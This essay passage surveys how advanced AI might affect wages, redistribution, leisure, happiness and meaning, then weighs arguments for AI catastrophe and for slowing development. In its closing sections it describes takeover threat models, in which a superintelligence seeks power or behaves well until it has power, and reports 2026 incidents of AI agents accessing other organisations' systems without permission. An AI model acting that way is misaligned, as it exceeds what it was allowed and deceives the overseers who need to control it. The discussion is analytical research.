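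Prices respond to surprises, so an impressive model could lower interest rates if it was slightly worse than investors had hoped. A fall in rates therefore does not mean investors thought AI was useless. Those two years also had few major releases, all before the agents of 2026, and other economic news can move bond markets in the same weeks as a release.

Interest rates could be misleading in other ways. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down even if they also expect rapid growth. The same could happen if most of the gains went to people who were already rich, because everyone else would still need savings. Investors who think rates are too low cannot easily correct them, because a bet on higher rates might take years to pay off and they could not spend the winnings from a bet on extinction.

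A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. When companies borrow hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres, they compete with other borrowers and push rates up, whether or not the data centres ever earn the money back.

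## Whether material abundance would make people's lives good

Workers can consistently expect rapid growth and save in case they lose their jobs, because output can rise while wages fall, with the difference going to whoever owns the machines. Even if AI did everything Amodei and Altman hope for and stayed under human control, how good people's lives were would still depend on how societies shared the output and whether people had what they need besides goods.

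### Wages when machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder and harder tasks over time. Automating a task raises productivity, which tends to raise wages, but it also pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which tends to lower them. Investment helps workers because extra machines are worth little unless someone does the tasks that machines can't.

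In the model, wages can collapse before machines can do every task. One unit of machinery does as much work as one person, and the simulations start with 4.6 units per worker, so machines supply 82% of the economy's capacity for work. As long as machines can do less than 82% of the tasks, people are scarce and earn more than a unit of machinery does. If machines could suddenly do 90% of the tasks, only 10% would still require people, who supply 18% of the capacity. The surplus workers would have to compete with machines, and everyone's pay would fall to what a unit of machinery earns. Wages recover if firms build enough machines to make people scarce again.

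| Scenario | How fast machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, never all of them | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All of them within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
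| Bout of automation | Many at once, then slowly | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year. With the settings Korinek and Suh use, a worker's yearly wage falls from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, while the yearly return on a unit of machinery rises from about 0.16 to 0.5. A household that owned no machinery would lose 64% of its income, while the income of one that owned the average 4.6 units at the start would rise from about 2.1 to 2.8, even if it never bought more.

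Korinek and Suh model one representative household instead of these two. It does all the work and owns all the machines, so its members always end up richer. Real ownership is far less even, and the economists in Karger's survey expected rapid AI progress to concentrate it further.

Scarce land and minerals would make things worse for workers, because they limit how much machinery is worth building. If the owners of such resources receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Customs or laws could help by reserving some jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing after machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also raise wages, but it would reduce output by a growing amount.

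Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, is more hopeful about pay. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he distinguishes work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy, from work that isn't, such as live performance. Machines eventually become able to do all of the essential work, though people may still do some of it alongside them, and some of the other work may still be done only by people. For either kind of work, nobody would pay a person more than it costs to replace them with computing power. That limit on pay stays roughly constant while output grows, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

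The fall could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers together manage about 10²¹, so eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would catch up in 16 to 23 years, or much sooner if a machine could do a person's job with less computation than a brain uses.

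Workers' pay need not fall just because their share of a growing economy shrinks. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they produce today. But this holds only if human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone would also need land, energy and factories, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. This is why wages can fall in Korinek and Suh's model, where machinery that used to earn 0.16 alongside a worker can now earn 0.5 without one. Restrepo accepts the point about land and energy, but answers that wages and rents together would still rise. That total can rise even if wages fall, so a worker who rents a home and owns no land could still be worse off.

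### Sharing the gains

People without capital would need some other claim on output, but the wage taxes that usually pay for transfers would raise less as wages fell as a share of national income. A 30% tax on wages raises 20% of national income when wages are two-thirds of it, but 3% when they are a tenth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, therefore expect governments to rely first on taxing what people spend, which reaches the owners of machines as well as workers. They also assess most of the other proposals in the table.

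| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | Tax spending, including AI services sold to households, and pay everyone an equal sum | Evasion, and little revenue if AI systems reinvest most output instead of selling it to people |
| Tax on robots or computing hardware | Charge the owners of the machines | Discourages the investment that would produce the abundance |
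| Public wealth fund | The government buys shares in AI and pays citizens from the returns | Very large sums, committed before anyone knows which companies will succeed |
| Windfall clause | AI companies promise to share exceptional profits | Companies make the promise voluntarily |
| Universal basic capital | Every citizen owns shares in AI companies | People short of money may sell them early |
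| Public computing power | Society owns the computers, as it might own land, and shares the income | Companies already own most of them |

The choice between taxing income and owning shares partly depends on timing. Paying each of America's 270 million adults $30,000 a year would cost about $8 trillion a year. A fund that earned 4% a year would need $200 trillion to cover that, which is more or less everything American households now own. If AI raised returns to 20%, the fund would need only $40 trillion. Korinek and Lockwood like shares as a form of insurance, because the fund would pay out when people most needed it, if AI took their jobs, and would earn little only if AI disappointed, when people would still have wages. But a government that waited until AI had clearly succeeded would have to buy the shares at prices that already reflected the success.

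OpenAI has proposed a fund of this kind in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the ideas also include higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. A public fund would be a large new buyer of AI companies' shares, so the proposal suits those companies better than a tax alone would.

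Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems use most output for their own expansion. Taxing human spending would then miss most of the economy, so governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly. The problem resembles managing a forest, where cutting too much stops the growth and cutting too little leaves people with nothing from it in their lifetimes. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. In a version with faster growth, where people want to enjoy more of the gains early, the best tax is about 11%.

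National schemes would not help people in other countries. An American fund could compensate an American call-centre worker, but a worker in Manila who lost the same job to the same AI would have no claim on it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few companies in rich countries already capture most of the value from AI, while people in poorer countries do much of the low-paid data work behind it.

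Recipients would also have less power to defend their payments. Workers can strike, and governments need them to produce and pay taxes. *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) compares a fully automated state to an oil state whose rulers neglect their citizens because their revenue comes from oil instead of taxes. Norway has avoided this, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil.

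### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of abundance in his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*. He expected living standards in the leading economies to be four to eight times higher within a century, and thought people might then work three hours a day, fifteen a week, mainly to satisfy their urge to have something to do. He was also uneasy about this future, and O'Neill and colleagues quote his warning that mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose".

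Keynes was roughly right about income but wrong about working hours. American output per person is now about six or seven times its 1930 level, depending on how one adjusts for prices, and Britain's is between four and five times. Americans worked about 2,300 hours a year in 1929, according to *The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007), and the OECD puts the figure at about 1,800 now. Spread over 52 weeks, that is a fall from 44 hours to 35, a little under a third of the way to the fifteen he predicted. Germans average about 26 hours a week.

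One explanation is that the typical worker never received the average gain. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2017) that widening inequality left many Americans unable to afford shorter hours. Inequality can't be the full explanation, because the people who gained most did not cut their hours most. Dora Costa found in *The Wage and the Length of the Work Day* (2000) that the worst-paid Americans worked the longest days in the 1890s, but by 1991 the best-paid did. Well-paid people give up more pay when they take an afternoon off, and many of them like their jobs.

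Another explanation is that wants grew along with incomes. A family could live at the standard of 1930 on far less than today's average wage, but it would have to do without antibiotics, air travel and often an indoor toilet. Keynes separated basic needs from the desire to feel superior to other people, which he admitted might be insatiable but expected to matter less.

People also took some of their extra leisure outside the working week, by studying longer and retiring. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst estimate in *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (2007) that American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women four to eight. Women's gain came from doing less housework, which Keynes's fifteen-hour week didn't count. The difference in working hours between Germany and the United States suggests that taxes, unions and holiday laws also affect how much people work,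 since both countries are rich enough to work much less.

Keynes's mistake is a good reason to doubt that people will stop working merely because they can afford to. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because Keynes imagined people choosing to work less while their work was still valuable. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, an hour of work loses most of its value, and people may have little choice about working less.

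### Money and happiness

Marinescu's *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article* treats income, happiness, and meaning and purpose as related but separate parts of wellbeing. Economists have argued about the link between income and happiness since 1974, when Richard Easterlin published *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* He found that rich Americans were happier than poor ones, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since the 1940s, even though the country had grown much richer. This could happen if people judge their incomes against their neighbours', because raising everyone's income would then make nobody feel better off.

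Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) disputed this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, using many more countries. They found that life satisfaction rises with income about as steeply between countries as within them. Each doubling of income goes with a rise of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, or about half a point on a ten-point scale, and they found no income at which the gains stop. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 therefore goes with about the same rise in satisfaction as going from $5,000 to $10,000.

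On that pattern, sevenfold growth should have raised American satisfaction by more than a point, but it has not. Stevenson and Wolfers accept that the United States is an exception and suggest inequality as a possible reason. Easterlin and colleagues (2010) replied in *The happiness–income paradox revisited* that happiness rises in booms and falls in recessions, but that over ten years or more it does not rise faster in countries that grow faster. The two sides still disagree about which countries and periods to compare. Neither gives much reason to expect another sevenfold rise to transform life in an already rich country.

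Such comparisons cannot show that money causes the difference, since cheerful people may also earn more. Lotteries come closer to an experiment. A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, *Lottery winners and accident victims*, found winners no happier than their neighbours, but it included only 22 winners. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini, surveyed thousands of Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by about 0.04 standard deviations, less than a tenth of a point, and the gain did not fade. The effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. In a related study, winners mostly kept working, and earned only about $1,100 a year less for each $100,000 they had won.

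Regular payments resemble a basic income more closely than a jackpot does. In an American trial that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that those receiving $1,000 worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent most of the freed time on leisure. A companion paper, *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that their stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had disappeared by the second. In a German trial with about 120 recipients of €1,200 a month, working hours stayed near 40 a week and life satisfaction rose, although the small sample means a wide margin of error.

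The same amount of money does more for poorer people. Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016), in *The Short-Term Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers to the Poor*, found that one-off grants averaging about $700 raised life satisfaction in rural Kenya by 0.17 standard deviations. That was four times the effect of $100,000 in Sweden, though the researchers in Kenya surveyed people much sooner after they received the money. If machines made goods cheap everywhere, most of the gain in happiness would probably be in poorer places, where Amodei is least sure the benefits will reach.

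### What people lose when they lose their work

Work seems to matter for reasons besides pay. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser (2009) combined more than 300 studies in *Unemployment impairs mental health* and found that 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Some may have lost their jobs because they were already unwell, but studies that follow people over time find that their mental health worsens when they lose a job and recovers when they find one. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998) concluded from German data that the loss of income explained only a small part of the harm.

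*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh that separated the effects of work and pay. Some were given weekly paid work and others the same money without work. The work improved psychological wellbeing, mostly among men, but the money alone did not. Two-thirds of the workers said they would keep working for a while without pay. However, the camps offered almost nothing else to do, so conditions there were very different from material abundance.

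The evidence on retirement points the other way. In *Does retirement improve health and life satisfaction?* (2018), Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov used the ages at which Americans qualify for pensions to separate the effect of retiring from the reasons people retire. They found that retirement made people more satisfied within four years and healthier later on. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became markedly more satisfied when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after and their incomes hardly changed.

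Much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from failing to do what others expect. Andrew Clark (2003) found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* that unemployed British men felt less bad where more of the people around them were also out of work. There would be no shame in being out of work if nobody had a job. O'Neill and colleagues are also encouraged by retirees, who find other sources of identity in their communities, caring for people and learning.

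They are less sure about losing the work itself, because AI may take the jobs people like. When O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations using 2013 estimates of exposure to automation, the most exposed jobs tended to be the least satisfying. With 2023 estimates, the pattern weakened or reversed, and the exposed jobs included teaching and therapy. They fear that a basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum" and prefer a guaranteed job in a field such as environmental restoration or mental health support. The refugee trial gives that idea some support. But people may value a guaranteed job less once they know that a machine could do it better and that the government created it to keep them busy.

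None of these groups lives in a society that has no use for human work. Lottery winners and people on basic income are surrounded by others who still go to work, and can get a job if they are bored. Retired people can look back on decades of being useful, and many now look after grandchildren whose parents have jobs. Unemployed people suffer from a stigma that might disappear if human work were no longer needed. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after AGI "we would not be missed". Researchers cannot test the effects of such a world by randomly assigning people to it.

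### Goods that stay scarce

Some of what people want can never be plentiful, because its value depends on others not having it. The economist Fred Hirsch called these things "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Examples include a house with the best view in town, a place at the most admired university and a senior post. One person in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and their legs ache. Hirsch thought that as countries grew richer, people would spend more of their effort competing for such goods, and growth would satisfy them less.

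In *Is more always better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students and staff at Harvard to test how much people care about rank. About half said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. Far fewer chose the higher rank over the larger amount when the question was about holidays. If people compare their leisure with others' less than they compare their income, a society that took its gains as free time might be more contented than one that took them as goods. But answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would do with real salaries.

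*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) adds land, energy, human attention and care to the things that could stay scarce after AGI. Attention is a positional good in that only a few people can have a million followers, but people can also give it away, so almost anyone can have a friend who listens. If machines took over most production, people would have more time to spend with friends and to compete for followers.

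### Purpose when nothing depends on people

*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) notes that writers define and use the term "meaning" inconsistently. It usually includes a sense of purpose and direction. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) gives the most thorough account of how abundance might threaten these. It imagines a "solved world" with mature technology, good government and no poverty.

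Bostrom distinguishes a shallow form of redundancy, in which people lose paid work but can still exercise, shop, study and raise children, from a deeper form, in which technology makes these activities pointless too. If a pill gives the same fitness as an hour's run, nobody has to run. If an AI knows someone's taste better than they do, it will choose better clothes for them than they would, and a robot might even be a better parent. Bostrom asks what reason people would then have to do anything.

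He finds that people could still feel pleasure, probably far more than today, and have rich experiences of art, nature and thought. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. They would also have some natural purposes. If a woman wants her husband to write her a poem, a better poem by a machine does not give her what she wants. Promises, traditions and friendships also create tasks that only a particular person can do.

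John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Ireland, welcomes the end of paid work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that most jobs are bad for people in ways they have learned to overlook, because employers control their time and conduct and the rewards are unfair. He worries more about automation outside work. If machines make the discoveries and solve the moral problems, people's own efforts no longer contribute to anything important in the world, and people may become passive recipients of whatever the machines provide.

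Danaher considers a "Cyborg Utopia", in which people merge with technology to stay useful, but he thinks this might preserve the competition and the bad jobs he wants to end. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people give up trying to be useful and devote themselves to games, crafts and communities of their own design. It doesn't have to happen on a computer. He builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles" and thought people in utopia would do little else.

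One objection is that a game matters less than a cure for cancer, and players know it. Chess is some evidence against this. A computer beat the world champion in 1997 and phones now play better than any person, yet more people play chess than ever. Most of them were never going to be the best player in the world, so they lost nothing when computers became better. Amodei's video game is the same sort of pleasure. But people who play chess today usually have something else in their lives that matters to other people, so we can't conclude from the popularity of chess that games alone would be enough.

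### Health, time and freedom from drudgery

The medical gains Amodei promises would be enormous even if healthy people then struggled to fill their days. The debate about purpose might seem remote to a person with dementia or a parent whose child has leukaemia, and serious illness also makes purpose hard to find. William Nordhaus, the economist who looked for signs of a singularity, estimated in *The Health of Nations* (2003) that longer lives were worth about as much to Americans over the 20th century as all the growth in their other consumption. Health gains are also not positional, since one person's working kidneys are no less valuable when a neighbour's work too.

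Health may also do more for happiness than money. *The Origins of Happiness* (Clark et al., 2018) estimates that ending depression and anxiety in rich countries would cut the number of people in misery by about 20%, compared with 5% for ending poverty. If AI cured most mental illness, it would relieve some of the unhappiness that people fear from losing their work.

People can value having a job and still dislike most of the hours they spend at it. In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience*, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (2004) asked 909 working women in Texas to reconstruct the previous day, and commuting and working were among the activities they had enjoyed least. A small amount of work may be enough to provide the mental health benefits of a job. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that British people who took up a job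 of up to eight hours a week gained as much in mental health as people who worked full time. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests that a society could share out whatever work remained, one day a week each, and keep much of the benefit.

Research on retirement doesn't show whether people could stay content without a job for much longer than a retirement lasts today. A worker who retires at 65 might live another 20 years, but someone who lived to 150 and never had a job would have more than a century of adult life to fill.

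## The case that a singularity would end in catastrophe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and die out. Anyone who worries about how to fill a century of leisure is assuming otherwise. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They state their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book review*, a sympathetic summary, explains that "it" means a superintelligence, built in something like today's circumstances with something like today's methods. The reviewer agrees with the conclusion but would add "probably" before "dies".

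### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

MIRI first claims that AI can become far more intelligent than people. Evolution could not easily give people bigger brains, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but a company can add more computers. MIRI therefore thinks AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best scientists for long. An intelligence explosion would leave people less time to react, but the argument does not require one.

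Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that developers cannot choose what such an AI wants. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its answers score well, and nobody writes a goal into it. They compare this to evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but left them with a taste for sugar and sex, so people now buy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise end up wanting something that went along with helpfulness only during training.

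In *The problem* (2025), MIRI argues that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people. Whatever its goal, it could probably achieve more with extra energy and computers, and with nobody able to switch it off. It could harm people without hating them, just as a builder who drains a marsh kills frogs without having anything against them. Philosophers call this the problem of power-seeking, and Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the argument relies on certain assumptions.

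Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that people would lose the conflict, because the AI would be better at planning, persuasion and inventing weapons. They argue that people would not get a second try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but AI developers can only practise on systems that are too weak to take over. The first real test of their methods would come with a system strong enough to kill everyone if the methods failed.

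According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares regard losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI. That is a very confident conclusion for an argument with five steps. Someone who thought each step 90% likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance of catastrophe at 59%. At 70% for each step, it would be 17%. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the case unproven, but even a 17% chance of extinction would be an excellent reason not to build superhuman AI.

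### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever rebelled. Companies now need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP, and pay for work equals about 60%. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more than voting to make institutions serve people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

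If AI did all this work better, competition would push people out. A firm that had a person check every decision would lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept human commanders might fear defeat by one that relied on AI. AI could also displace people in culture. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could keep spreading an idea however many people it hurt.

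Fixing one of these problems could make another worse. For instance, an income paid from taxes on AI companies would replace lost wages but deepen the one-sided dependence on government that Drago and Laine warn about.

In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of spending and decisions shrinks. AI would still pass the tests of ability, adoption and output, and people might feel well off for years. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities. This could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

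*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. A slow loss of power would give voters and governments many chances to respond, perhaps with the help of AI that did what they asked. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those gaining from AI would use their money and influence to prevent a response. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, but they suggest ways to detect it, such as tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes. Without such measurements, it is hard to tell a dangerous loss of influence from ordinary delegation.

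### Misuse and weak links

People could also cause a catastrophe by using obedient AI to do harm. In *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Charles Jones imagines someone asking a future chatbot to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox that causes no symptoms for three weeks. The world has managed nuclear weapons, he says, because very few people controlled them. He doubts it would be as lucky if all eight billion people could cause destruction on that scale.

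Jones also thinks the weak links that delay AI's benefits could hasten its harms, because damaging one task can stop everything that depends on it. His example is a criminal using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

In the formula for an economy made of tasks, losing most of one task can lower output far more than making that task unlimited would raise it. Suppose production requires ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. If AI made one of them unlimited, output would rise by less than 5%, while an attack that cut the same task to a tenth of its normal level would reduce output by about 74%. Firms would eventually find ways around the damage, but in the first days after an attack they might have even fewer substitutes than this elasticity implies.

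Attackers face weak links too. Making a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory skill as well as knowledge, and AI models from mid-2025 did not clearly help novices complete laboratory work. Cyberattacks have fewer physical steps, so they are more likely to improve as fast as the models do. A Princeton summary of Jones and Tonetti's work suggests that a 75-year wait for explosive growth might also give people time to deal with the risk of extinction.

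### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, asks what chance of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones writes the value of a year of life as:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption per person, with today's level set at 1, and death has a value of zero. The higher γ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. The constant ū is set so that a year of life today is worth about six times a year's consumption. Jones bases this on a common American estimate of $250,000 for a year of life, compared with annual consumption of about $40,000 per person.

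If γ is 2, the formula becomes u = 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 at today's level of consumption, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 7 if it becomes infinite. So unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now.

Now suppose AI would either deliver infinite consumption immediately or kill everyone. Without AI, consumption would keep growing by 2% a year, and the average future year would have a value of 6.5 after discounting. A year with infinite consumption would have a value of 7. The gamble is therefore worth taking only if the chance of survival times 7 is more than 6.5, which means the risk of extinction must be below 7.1%.

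The table gives the highest one-time risk worth taking in Jones's model. In the columns with longer lives, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
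| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is close to 1, extra consumption keeps so much of its value that a society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. Jones says he would never take that bet. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. In his 2025 talk, he set even lower limits for 10% growth, at 2% and 0.5%.

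Longer lives change the result because they directly offset the risk of death. People who already have plenty gain far more from another century of life than from another television. If γ is 2, the median AI researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster is too high to accept for growth alone, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. The case for taking the risk therefore depends heavily on promised medical advances that AI has barely begun to deliver.

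Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and much less discounting of the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people place more value on the future that extinction would destroy. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because so many future people would benefit. Part of that rise comes from population growth, but even with a fixed number of births and no discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

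Many people would reject that conclusion. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although only extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Jones accepts that people who care about this difference might accept less risk. The model also assumes that a single planner chooses for everyone. Poor people would gain more from growth and might accept more risk than rich people, but neither group can take the risk without imposing it on the other.

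### Resilience and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread like earlier technologies, think people can keep control without understanding all of a superintelligence's reasoning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that a company can limit a system's access, monitor it and install automatic shut-offs. They also think an AI that badly misread its instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever enough system might behave well until it had power. Good behaviour in small jobs is weak evidence against this, but there is also little evidence so far that any AI could keep up such a plan for years.

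Narayanan and Kapoor recommend countering misuse through resilience, meaning many separate defences outside the model. An AI cannot always distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so email filters have to catch the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one could then affect everyone. Jones's reasoning about weak links also supports building backups, since losing one payment system does much less damage if another can take over. Resilience is less reassuring against a virus that spreads before anyone has symptoms.

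### Doubts about an AI's goals

MIRI's claim that most possible goals would be bad for people does not show that training is likely to produce one of them. Most possible strings of letters are not English sentences, yet language models reliably write English because training does not select strings at random. Training might favour decent goals in the same way. However, developers can check a model's English by reading it, but they cannot always check its goals by testing it, because two systems with different goals can behave identically in every test.

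In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for catastrophe relies on two different meanings of intelligence. To surpass people at everything, an AI needs general intelligence, which seems to include the ability to reflect on its goals. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal holds only for a narrower skill, finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, a superintelligence could question a foolish goal. It might still not care about people, though, and a system with only the narrower skill could still be very dangerous.

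### Whether talk of doom exaggerates AI's power

Some critics think warnings of extinction are a kind of advertising, since a company that says its product could end the world also implies the product is extraordinarily powerful. Others think the warnings distract from harms such as fraud and discrimination. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines such objections.

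*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that regulators need to deal with both kinds of risk. A danger that large would deserve attention even if it were unlikely. It is reasonable to suspect that the warning is advertising when it comes from a company selling AI, but that suspicion hardly applies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build the product. In either case, the speaker's motives don't settle whether the warning is true.

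### What the incidents of 2026 support

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents accessed other organisations' computer systems without permission several times in 2026. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably predict or confine their agents, and that agents will use unauthorised methods to complete a task. They weaken the argument that the companies' ordinary precautions are enough.

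The breaches do not show that the agents had lasting goals of their own or wanted power. People also discovered the breaches and could still stop the agents. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that a system able to prevent people from stopping it would not give this kind of warning. This explains why reassuring evidence is weak, but the two still need other evidence that such a system is coming.

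### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

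Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

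Jones's 2025 talk helps explain why the leaders of AI companies might all want to slow down and still keep racing. Each can reason that rivals would continue anyway, so stopping alone would give up the lead without making anyone much safer. An agreement could change that if each company could verify that the others were complying. It could also protect the lead of the companies already in front, so governments have a reason not to let those companies set the terms.

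Jones suggests taxing AI chips at perhaps ten times their price and spending the revenue on safety research. He thinks China might agree to a similar tax if independent inspectors could check both countries, because China would not want to risk extinction either. He also argues that spending $100 billion a year on safety, about 0.3% of American GDP, would be easy to justify. If the government values a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. This calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk.

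### Why the two fears lead to different policies

For someone who expects catastrophe, delaying advanced AI can be worthwhile even if many people die as a result. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, postponing it for a year would lead to about 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than eight billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. However, McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a safe superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delaying it would leave people exposed to those for longer.

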